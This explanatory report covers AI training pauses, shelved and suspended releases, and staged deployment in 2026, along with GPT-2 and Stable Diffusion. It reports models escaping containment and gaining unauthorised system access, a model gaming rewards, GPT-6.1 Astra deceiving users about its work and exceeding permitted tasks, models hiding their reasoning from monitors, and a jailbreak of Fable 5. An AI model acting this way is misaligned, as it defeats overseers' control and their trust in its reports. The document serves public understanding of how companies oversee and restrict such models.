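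Work restarted on 1 October, which OpenAI said in its statement was 11 days after the pause began. That count starts on 20 September, when only the affected run had stopped. OpenAI decided on the wider pause later and had announced it by 25 September, so the wider pause lasted at most 11 days and may have lasted only six.

Reports also give different dates for the incident. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a syndicated story, puts it on 2 September. Business Standard, which quotes the incident report at length, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) put it on 20 September. The later date is almost certainly correct, because it comes from OpenAI's incident report and fits the company's count of 11 days, whereas 2 September was 29 days before the restart. The syndicated story may have dropped the zero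 from "20".

Some coverage also gave a misleading impression of the cause. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, an Associated Press story, would lead readers to assume that the probing caused the pause, but OpenAI attributed the pause to the 20 September incident in its own report. The story had the order of events right, since OpenAI had disclosed the probing incidents, which dated from the summer, a few hours before the decision to pause. It also called the pause a decision to "halt development", which was broader than anything OpenAI had announced.

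OpenAI tightened security before it resumed frontier training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It blocked internet access and used teams of AI agents to look for other ways out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company said it had fixed. OpenAI then said it knew of no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing, which does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit.

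The Straits Times dated the news of the restart to 23 October, three weeks after the restart happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that evaluates AI safety, had reported weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Their review also did not check the September pause, because they had carried it out for another purpose.

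### Anthropic's pauses

OpenAI's disclosure in July led Anthropic to investigate its own tests. Anthropic found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and reported them on 30 July. This roughly matches Alaga and Schuett's proposal that developers should hear about each other's failures, although no agreement required Anthropic to act.

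In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic reported that it had paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones. It had also paused some of its RL on unreleased models for several weeks.

Both kinds of evaluation had resumed by the time of the post. For the internal evaluations, Anthropic had built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person, and had moved high-risk tests to more secure environments. It also asked outside testers who work with less restricted models to commit to a set of practices, such as checking before each evaluation that the environment is sealed. Anthropic uses outside partners because they provide an independent assessment and more varied tests than it could build alone. It had to do without both while external tests were paused.

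The RL pause applied to *environments*, the simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores. A training run usually draws on many environments, so a company can remove the riskiest and continue training the model on the rest. Anthropic paused only "higher-risk" environments and did not say how many there were or how much of its training used them. Most of the RL had resumed by the end of August. Some environments still needed human review, and others needed an improved monitor.

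The pause is hard to compare with OpenAI's without those figures. The forum post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* treats it as the counterpart of OpenAI's two-week pause but says it "seems smaller in magnitude". That is plausible, because Anthropic's pause covered particular environments while OpenAI paused RL on its latest models more generally, but the published information is not enough to confirm it. The Axios headline *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) was accurate because it included the word "some".

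Outsiders probably could not have noticed this pause in higher-risk RL while it was happening. It began after the incidents and lasted several weeks, so it was probably under way on 19 August. Yet that day, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

### Slowdowns, holds and engineering stops

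A pause stops a named activity completely for a time, while a slowdown lets it continue at a lower rate or on a smaller scale. The two are easy to confuse because pausing part of the work slows down the whole. When OpenAI first announced its concerns about Astra, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would "slow down development" of the model and then referred to "this pause in its development". OpenAI paused many of its Astra workloads, which slowed the model's development but did not stop it.

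A company can also slow down without pausing anything. OpenAI's new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the inference it monitors. As long as this monitoring is required, the company can do less research with the same chips. In spring 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some of its researchers left training work to help with safeguards and security. Each team had to meet "strict exit criteria" before returning to its usual work.

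Companies often call all of this "pacing". According to Axios, the frontier companies have settled on the word because it sounds milder, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is stopping. Anthropic uses it both for a coordinated, industry-wide arrangement that outsiders can verify, which it would like to see "as soon as possible", and for decisions within one company that put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. Within a company, a month-long pause would qualify, but so would one extra day of testing, so a company that promises to pace its own work has not promised to stop any of it.

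A *hold* on a future run stops nothing on the day the company announces it, and its effect depends on when the run would have begun. OpenAI's hold would have delayed its largest RL run by almost four weeks if the planned start was 1 August, but by only three days if it was 25 August. OpenAI did not publish the planned date.

OpenAI's statements also leave it unclear whether the run had begun before the hold. On 18 August, OpenAI called it a "planned" run that was on hold. On 1 September, it said it had "restarted" a run that was "previously paused". If training had already begun, this was a pause in the ordinary sense, and OpenAI presumably had a checkpoint to continue from.

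Training also stops for routine reasons, such as faulty chips or a bug in the code, and restarts once developers have fixed the fault. But a fault can also affect how the model behaves, which makes it harder to tell an engineering stop from a safety pause. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards during reinforcement learning. The company discarded three days of training, changed the environments and continued from an earlier checkpoint. It did this to correct the model's behaviour, not because it considered the model too dangerous to train.

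In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its main RL environments for about a month. It had been producing them faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could game, and restored them only after fixing them. The freeze applied to changes in the environments, so it was not a pause in training, although teams may have had less to train on during repairs.

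An engineering stop and a safety pause differ most clearly in what has to happen before work resumes. An engineering stop can end once the system works again, while a safety pause also requires evidence that the company has reduced the danger. OpenAI's September pause required both. The company had to close the gap in its internet restrictions and also search for weaknesses it did not yet know about, and it found several.

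## Delaying, suspending and withdrawing a release

During the training pauses of 2026, customers mostly kept the models they already had. But a company can also keep a finished model from customers, or take away one they already use. Companies and journalists call these actions a delay, shelving, suspension, withdrawal or retirement, and often use the words interchangeably.

| | What the company does | Had it released the model? | Does development continue? | Can it reverse the step? |
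|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Moves a planned release to a later date | No | Usually, often on the same model | Yes, by releasing the model |
| Shelving | Drops a planned release and sets no new date | No | Often on a successor, which may reuse the base model | Yes, while it keeps the weights |
| Suspension | Stops access, with the possibility of restoring it | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Withdrawal | Ends access because of a fault or danger, with no plan to restore it | Yes | Often on a replacement | Yes for a hosted model, but published weights stay in circulation |
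| Retirement | Stops serving a model that it has replaced or no longer wants to support | Yes | Only on successors | Usually, though companies seldom do |

On the planned launch day, outsiders can't tell a delayed model from a shelved one, because the difference is whether the company still plans to release it. Companies can also change their plans after a release. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and returned users to an earlier version. That August, it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored the old model to paying customers within days because many had complained.

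### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to GPT-6 Astra planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and it went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it also used external tools when this was unsafe.

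These faults may have been a side effect of an improvement. GPT-6.1 was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult, and a model that keeps trying has more chances to overstep a limit. OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done.

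The press described this decision differently. Rai wrote that OpenAI had shelved the release. Mint used "pauses" in its headline and "scrapped" in its first sentence, and the Romanian news agency Mediafax used "abandons" in its headline, *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. "Pauses" is the most misleading because it suggests that OpenAI still intended to release GPT-6.1, whereas Mediafax reported that the company gave no new date. Readers could also confuse it with the training pause OpenAI had announced a few days earlier, after an incident with a different model.

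OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it shelved GPT-6.1. Pre-training takes weeks or months, and RL on OpenAI's most capable models did not resume until 1 October, so the company probably built GPT-6.2 on an existing base model, perhaps the one used for GPT-6.1. GPT-6.1's problems were with respecting limits and being honest about its own work. Developers largely shape these behaviours in post-training, so OpenAI could drop the finished version and retrain the same base model.

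Bloomberg (2026) reported that OpenAI had held GPT-6.1 back to establish stronger safeguards. But the improvements it reported in GPT-6.2 are mostly commercial: documents and spreadsheets that follow the user's directions more closely, greater efficiency, and a higher score than Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work. They don't show how GPT-6.2 compares with GPT-6.1 on the two faults that Jain described.

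Jain also described OpenAI's high bar as applying to models that it ships to users. A model that falls below that bar can still be used internally, so outsiders cannot tell from the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 whether OpenAI's staff stopped using it.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. On the same day it gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department about both models.

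The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, imposed a licence requirement but did not tell Anthropic to take the models down. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, Anthropic needed a licence before it exported either model or transferred it to any foreign person anywhere in the world. American export rules can treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The requirement therefore covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, but not US citizens or permanent residents.

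The government's order restricted access only for foreigners, so on paper Anthropic could have kept serving Americans. But the order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. To comply, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was disabling both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

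The trigger was a report from Amazon researchers who had found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. According to Anthropic, the researchers essentially asked Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's account that Amazon raised the problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that several weaker models had found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, Amazon's findings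 did not reveal an ability unique to Fable 5. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and had much to gain from the result. The tests also covered only what Amazon's researchers obtained, and the government may have worried about what a more determined attacker could get with a similar jailbreak.

Access came back in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but returned first, probably because the government could name everyone who would receive it. On 30 June he lifted the requirement on both models altogether, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

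The length of the suspension depends on whose access is counted. The export controls lasted 18 days (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5's users waited about 19 days, and organisations approved for Mythos 5 waited at least 14. Other organisations in the Mythos programme may have waited longer, because on 30 June Anthropic and the government were still discussing when to readmit them.

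Anthropic says Lutnick's first letter gave no details of the security concern, so the company had to find out from officials what would satisfy them. It trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and government researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change. It also promised, among other things, earlier government access to new models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that easing officials' worries about the guardrails was the key to the reversal.

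Customers got the same model back with a new, stricter classifier that filters requests. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

| | GPT-6.1 Astra | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Which activity? | A planned release | Access to two released models |
| For whom? | Customers | Foreign nationals under the order; all customers in practice |
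| How long? | No new date; a successor came out after 50 days | 18 days from the order to its end |
| Who decides? | OpenAI | The commerce secretary, though Anthropic chose to cut off everyone |
| What ends it? | Nothing stated | No published condition; in practice, a new classifier and several pledges |
| Who can check? | Anyone can see that there was no launch, but the test results come from OpenAI | Any customer could see that access had gone; government researchers tested the new safeguards |

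Lutnick made the decision largely on his own, and it is doubtful that he had the legal authority to do so. The head of the department's export-control bureau later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026). Mayer Brown notes that the bureau had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to let the bureau regulate remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the bureau could not already do so.

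The department might answer that access can amount to a transfer because of *distillation*, which is asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. A skilled engineer can also partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the export rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent. In his letter of 26 June he had reserved the right to change the licence requirements again if circumstances changed.

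### Why published weights cannot be recalled

Anthropic complained that the government was "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". A hosted model such as Fable 5 is technically easy to recall, because the company can refuse every user's requests and later start accepting them again.

If Anthropic had published the weights, it could not have done this, because downloaded copies work without any connection to the developer. Users also compress the weights to run on cheaper machines or train them further, and share the results under other names. A developer that later discovered a danger would have to find all these files, on computers in many countries, and persuade every owner to delete them.

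A developer that has published a model's weights could try to withdraw them by deleting its download page, asking other websites to remove copies, and asking cloud companies to stop running the model for customers. This would hinder people who lack the hardware to run a large model themselves, but not a well-equipped attacker who already had the weights. Developers can also lose control of weights they never meant to publish. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. Meta had some copies taken down, but others continued to circulate.

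Publishing corrected weights does not solve the problem either, because people can keep using the old version, and those who want the flaw are the most likely to do so. When a company hosts the model, a new classifier applies to all customers as soon as the company installs it.

Export law also has less power over a model once its weights are published. As Harvard Law Review notes, American export rules exempt widely disseminated software, and Anthropic might have tried to use this exemption even for a hosted model. The exemption would fit weights that anyone can download better, so a government, like a developer, has to act before publication.

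The suspension of Fable 5 may have made this harder. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the episode showed allies they could lose a frontier model overnight, and that such restrictions may push other countries towards open-weight models. No government can suspend those models, so relying on them would protect these countries against a decision in Washington.

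### What the European Commission can order

Anthropic did not object to governments blocking unsafe models, but it wanted them to do so through a transparent process set out in statute. The EU AI Act has such a process for general-purpose models. RUSI describes its early stages, in which the Commission can demand information from a provider and evaluate the model, using independent experts if it wishes.

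Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission may then request that a provider comply with its legal duties, reduce a systemic risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". It may request risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at Union level. The Act does not attach that condition to the third and most drastic measure, which the Commission may request where "necessary and appropriate". A provider would no doubt argue that a recall is appropriate only if the concern is at least as serious.

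A provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a Commission request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026. It may discuss the problem with the provider before making a request, and can make any commitments the provider offers legally binding. It must normally state its grounds and give the provider at least ten working days to respond, though it can act without hearing the provider if the matter is urgent. By comparison, the American controls on Fable 5 began without notice and lasted little more than ten working days.

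Under the Act, withdrawing an AI system means preventing one that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recalling it means getting it back from those who already use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. The Act defines both terms only for systems, so applying them to models requires some interpretation. Withdrawing a hosted model would presumably mean closing it to new customers, and recalling it would mean cutting off existing ones as well. If the weights had been published, the provider could withdraw the model by removing its download page, but could not complete a recall. The Act defines a recall as a measure "aiming" to achieve its result, so a provider that made every reasonable effort might still comply.

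The power is also limited to the EU market, so a company could recall a model there and continue to sell it in America. If the company had never put the model on the EU market, the Commission would have nothing to withdraw, unless it could show that the company's internal use counts as placing the model on the market.

### When a delay becomes a decision not to release

Companies may never put their most advanced models on the market. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. Staff were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models to the public and keep them for internal use. Some wanted to stop training new ones altogether, while others thought the problems could be fixed.

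Mills cites more than two dozen sources familiar with these debates, so the story is unlikely to reflect only a few discontented people. But the sources are anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a small share of two large workforces. The companies' replies do not contradict the sources. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

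Neither company had announced that it would never release these models, but a company can keep calling a release delayed for years. A delay becomes a decision not to release when nothing the company has promised or is working on could end it. For GPT-6.1, this had happened by 17 November at the latest, when OpenAI had a better model on sale and no reason to launch the old one. It had probably happened on 28 September, because OpenAI set no pass mark for GPT-6.1 and no date for another attempt, although its explanation implied what a releasable model would have to do.

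The models in Mills's story are a harder case because "when it is safe" looks like an exit condition, but the company might be unable to tell whether it had been met. Researchers do not yet know how to control these models. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced ones have hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. If so, a good test result would be weak evidence of safety, and the delay would last until someone invented a more trustworthy test, which may never happen.

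An open-ended delay can still be the honest choice, because a company that sets a launch date puts itself under pressure to keep it, whatever the tests find. The company could instead set a deadline for deciding again and publishing its reasons. Outsiders would then at least learn whether it was still trying to make the model fit for release.

They have reason to want to know, because an unreleased model can remain in heavy use. Some of the employees' proposals would also make it harder to tell whether a model has been released. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes one that would offer limited access through products for business, science and mathematics. The company has released a model if customers' requests reach it through such a product, however narrow, but the model is still internal if only the company's staff run it and publish what it produces. For example, an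 Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, that came from an unreleased version of Claude.

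## Staged release and phased deployment

In a *staged release*, a developer makes a model available to outsiders in steps instead of opening it to everyone at once. Each step adds users or capabilities, or allows freer forms of access. Solaiman defines the term more narrowly, as a release in stages "over a predetermined amount of time". The developer is supposed to use the time between stages to reduce risk, for instance by watching for malicious users and researching possible harms.

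Her definition is part of a six-level scale of access, which she calls a gradient. The first level is fully closed systems, which nobody outside the developer can use. The next four are staged release, hosted access through a website or app, API access, and downloadable weights. The last is fully open systems, whose developers publish everything, including the training data. Outsiders can study a more open model more thoroughly, but its developer has less control over how people use it.

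Staged release fits awkwardly on this scale because it is a way of moving between the other levels. Solaiman classifies each model by how its developer first released it, so she lists OpenAI's GPT-2 as staged, although anyone can now download it.

### What changes between stages

Developers can stage a release along several lines, and often combine them.

| What changes | Earlier stage | Later stage |
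|---|---|---|
| Model size | A small version | Larger versions from the same family |
| Audience | A few chosen partners | All customers |
| Interface | A website | An API, so that customers can build the model into their own software |
| Features | Questions and answers | Fine-tuning, running code or browsing the web |
| Region | One country | Other countries |
| Weights | On the developer's servers | Available to download |

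OpenAI, for example, released its image generator DALL·E 2 one interface at a time. At first, people could use it only on a website, and the API followed seven months later.

What a developer can learn from one stage depends on what will change at the next. If the next stage releases a larger model, early users have tried a weaker one and may never have seen the abilities that make the larger one dangerous. If only the audience changes, early users may still behave differently from later ones. Twenty hand-picked companies, for example, are unlikely to attack a model's safeguards as persistently as criminals will after the public launch. Experience with a hosted model is an especially poor guide to what will happen once its weights are public and the developer's filters and monitoring no longer apply.

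A stage can open on a set date or when the evidence supports it. If safety tests take longer than planned, a stage with a fixed date opens anyway unless somebody steps in, while one that depends on the test results stays closed. Dates are still useful because some evidence, such as reports of misuse, only builds up with time. A developer could combine the two by setting a minimum wait and also requiring good results. There is no standard length for the wait. Solaiman writes that substantial research on a system's effects on society generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years.

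### GPT-2

The best-known staged release, and one of the earliest, began on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2. Given a short opening, GPT-2 could write several paragraphs of plausible text. The largest of its four versions had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI published only the smallest version because it feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. It also withheld the training data and training code, and promised to discuss its strategy again in six months.

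| Date in 2019 | Version published |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

Between these dates, OpenAI studied the models itself and gave the larger versions to outside researchers under agreements. A team at Cornell University found that 72 per cent of readers in one sample considered GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that GPT-2 could be trained to write propaganda for extremist ideologies. Other partners studied bias and ways of detecting machine-written text.

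The Cornell team asked people to score the credibility of the models' text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version averaged 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. On this measure, releasing the largest model added little to the danger OpenAI had already accepted in August by releasing the 774-million version. OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the largest model's output, but considered it too inaccurate to rely on alone. The company reported no strong evidence that anyone had misused the versions already published.

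OpenAI also considered how likely others were to build the same model. A rival copy reduces what a developer can achieve by withholding its own version, though it doesn't make the model safer. In August 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy, which they said cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. OpenAI released its version more than two months later.

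Many machine learning researchers had objected to the staging from the start. They accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract publicity, and complained that other scientists couldn't check its results without the full model. The copy from Brown gave them another argument, since it suggested that withholding the weights would not stop anyone with moderate skill and money. OpenAI's defenders replied that developers needed to practise careful release while the stakes were still low, and that a few months' notice gave people time to develop detection methods.

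It is hard to say who was right about GPT-2 itself. The feared wave of misuse did not come in 2019, but GPT-2 may have been too weak to cause one, and nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February. The copy shows that the staging had become much less effective by August, though the first six months may still have been useful. The defenders' argument about practice has held up better, because later models did become far more dangerous.

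Solaiman writes that the staging "sparked debate among some" but that others still recommended the method. She was not a neutral observer, having been lead author on OpenAI's report about the release. She finds that, among language models up to 2022, developers restricted access more often after GPT-2, especially to larger models from large companies. Commercial interests could explain much of that trend, since a company that sells access to a model has little reason to give away the weights.

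### Stable Diffusion

OpenAI could not have reversed any stage of GPT-2's release, because nobody can recall published weights. A developer that hosts a model before publishing its weights can still withdraw it during the hosted stage.

Stability AI staged the release of its image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, letting people use a hosted version before it released the weights to the public. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release began. The hosted stage therefore ended because of a leak rather than a set date or a test result.

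The leak probably changed little, because Stability AI had always meant to publish the weights and did so on 22 August. It would have mattered much more if the company had planned to watch how people used the hosted version for six months first. Solaiman concludes that developers who stage a release need to prevent leaks during it. That is difficult if researchers receive the weights early, as Meta later found with LLaMA. OpenAI took the same risk when it shared the larger versions of GPT-2 with its partners, but no leak is known.

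### Phased deployment, gradual rollout and iterative deployment

*Phased deployment* means a rollout in planned steps. People often use it as a synonym for staged release, but it can also describe steps unrelated to danger. When OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 models to the public on 9 July 2026, Android Authority (2026) warned that access might take 24 hours to reach everyone. Software companies routinely spread a launch over hours or days, usually called a *gradual rollout*, so that their servers can handle the load and engineers can catch faults before they affect every customer.

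A gradual rollout can continue after a company has declared a model generally available. OpenAI's Arabic-language release notes, *ملاحظات الإصدار* (2026), label GPT-6.1 Terra (a different model from the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra) "GA", for general availability, in the entry for 26 October. But Terra was still "rolling out" to Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu accounts in ChatGPT's work and coding products, and what customers could do with it depended on their plan, region and workspace settings. A customer without Terra that week might have been waiting for a technical update or needed a different subscription, and neither would be evidence that OpenAI was worried about the model.

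One announcement can limit access for both security and capacity reasons. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI restricted its new models to a small group of partners for security reasons. It also announced a very fast version of Sol on Cerebras chips, available only to "select customers" at first because capacity was limited. OpenAI said it would widen access to this version as it added capacity.

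A staged rollout can be a safety measure or a way of managing servers or sales, depending on what would stop it. Whatever the company calls the steps, they reduce risk if the developer is looking for signs of misuse or dangerous behaviour and would halt if it found them, but not if only an overloaded server would stop the rollout. The time between steps also matters, because engineers can spot a crash within minutes, but 24 hours is too short for most research into how people misuse a model. Some rollouts serve both purposes, and a company that watches for both crashes and misuse can fairly call its rollout a safety measure.

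*Iterative deployment*, a term associated with OpenAI, covers a longer period and more than one model. The company releases a series of increasingly capable models and tries to learn from each before releasing the next. In February 2023, OpenAI argued that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt to it and regulate it. It also expected to learn things from real use that it could not discover in a laboratory.

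Staged release restricts access to one model for a time, whereas a company that follows iterative deployment can open every model to everyone on the first day. GPT-2 had features of both, because OpenAI publicly released a more capable model at each stage.

Whether iterative deployment makes people safer depends on how much stronger each model is than the last, and on whether the company would hold back the next model if the last one caused trouble. If each model is only slightly stronger, people can prepare for the next by dealing with the problems of the current one. This works less well when the next model is much stronger. Defending against a model that finds software flaws is some preparation for one that can break into a network unaided, but perhaps not much. Iterative deployment also gives a company a reason to release models, because the public learns nothing from a model it doesn't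 release. A promise of iterative deployment is therefore weak evidence that the company will delay a release.

### The executive order of June 2026

The American government adopted a kind of staging in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up two things.

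The agencies had to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking and other cyber tasks. They would use it to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide whether a model met the threshold, after consulting other officials. The definition does not cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

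They also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can:

1. ask the government whether a model in development is a covered frontier model;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners";
3. work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners. The order doesn't set how long those partners have the model to themselves, and it doesn't mention public release as a later stage. Press summaries often left out these details. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* describes the government's review period as up to 30 days "before release", which could suggest that the public gets the model when the 30 days end. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity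 directives* (2026) drops the words "up to", which turns a maximum into a fixed period.

An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Federal News Network reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the cut to 30 a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases, by letting the government test a model while they ran their own final checks. That is plausible for the government's 30 days, but it leaves out the partner stage. If a company would otherwise have released the model directly to the public, the time when only partners have it delays the public release.

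The partner stage also has a different purpose from the stages of GPT-2's release. OpenAI's partners in 2019 were researchers who studied the model, while the order's trusted partners are meant to use the model they receive to "promote secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A bank or power company that gets a strong hacking model early can find and repair flaws in its own systems before attackers have the same tool. The stage should then last until the partners have fixed enough of the flaws they find, and tests of the model alone would not show when they have.

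Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out that the order contains no criteria for choosing partners. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that officials could use this omission against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* repeats his warning and adds that the Department of Defense had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which the company was fighting in court.

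Developers do not have to take part, and Section 3 ends by ruling out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. CBS News reported that the framework itself was final in August (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) but still unpublished in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models it covers.

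### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI began a "limited preview" of GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, while the agencies were still designing the framework. The series had three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper model for everyday work; and Luna, the cheapest and fastest. OpenAI had wanted a broad launch. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 was about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

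Reports put the group at about 20 partners. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, describes 20 partners with access through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. That figure may be incomplete, because OpenAI's post mentions access through its own API and its coding product, Codex. OpenAI also expected to add partners the following week.

It is unclear how much say the government had over which partners were included. In its post, OpenAI says only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that the government had to clear customers first, and that OpenAI described the process as sharing names and receiving feedback. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, reports that the government approved each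 partner individually. OpenAI's description of "feedback" does not establish whether it could have admitted a company that officials opposed.

The end of the preview was just as ambiguous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and OpenAI announced that it would launch two days later. A White House official disputed this account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

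The order rules out mandatory approval, as the official said, but OpenAI had reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. Two weeks before the preview, Anthropic had switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Commerce Secretary Lutnick imposed export controls on them. Lutnick discussed GPT-5.6 with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, two days before the preview. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" the model. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the result an "informal" licensing regime. That seems a fair description of the pressure on OpenAI, though no law would have stopped it from launching.

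OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced general availability on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman had hoped for "a couple of weeks", and OpenAI had planned about two more weeks of attacks by human testers, so the preview lasted about as long as the company expected. Nobody published a standard that GPT-5.6 had to meet, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI moved to general release because of the test results or because the planned testing period had ended.

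| | GPT-2's largest version | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which activity? | Publishing the weights | General access to three hosted models |
| For whom? | Everyone except OpenAI and its research partners | Everyone except OpenAI, government testers and the approved partners |
| How long? | Almost nine months | 13 days |
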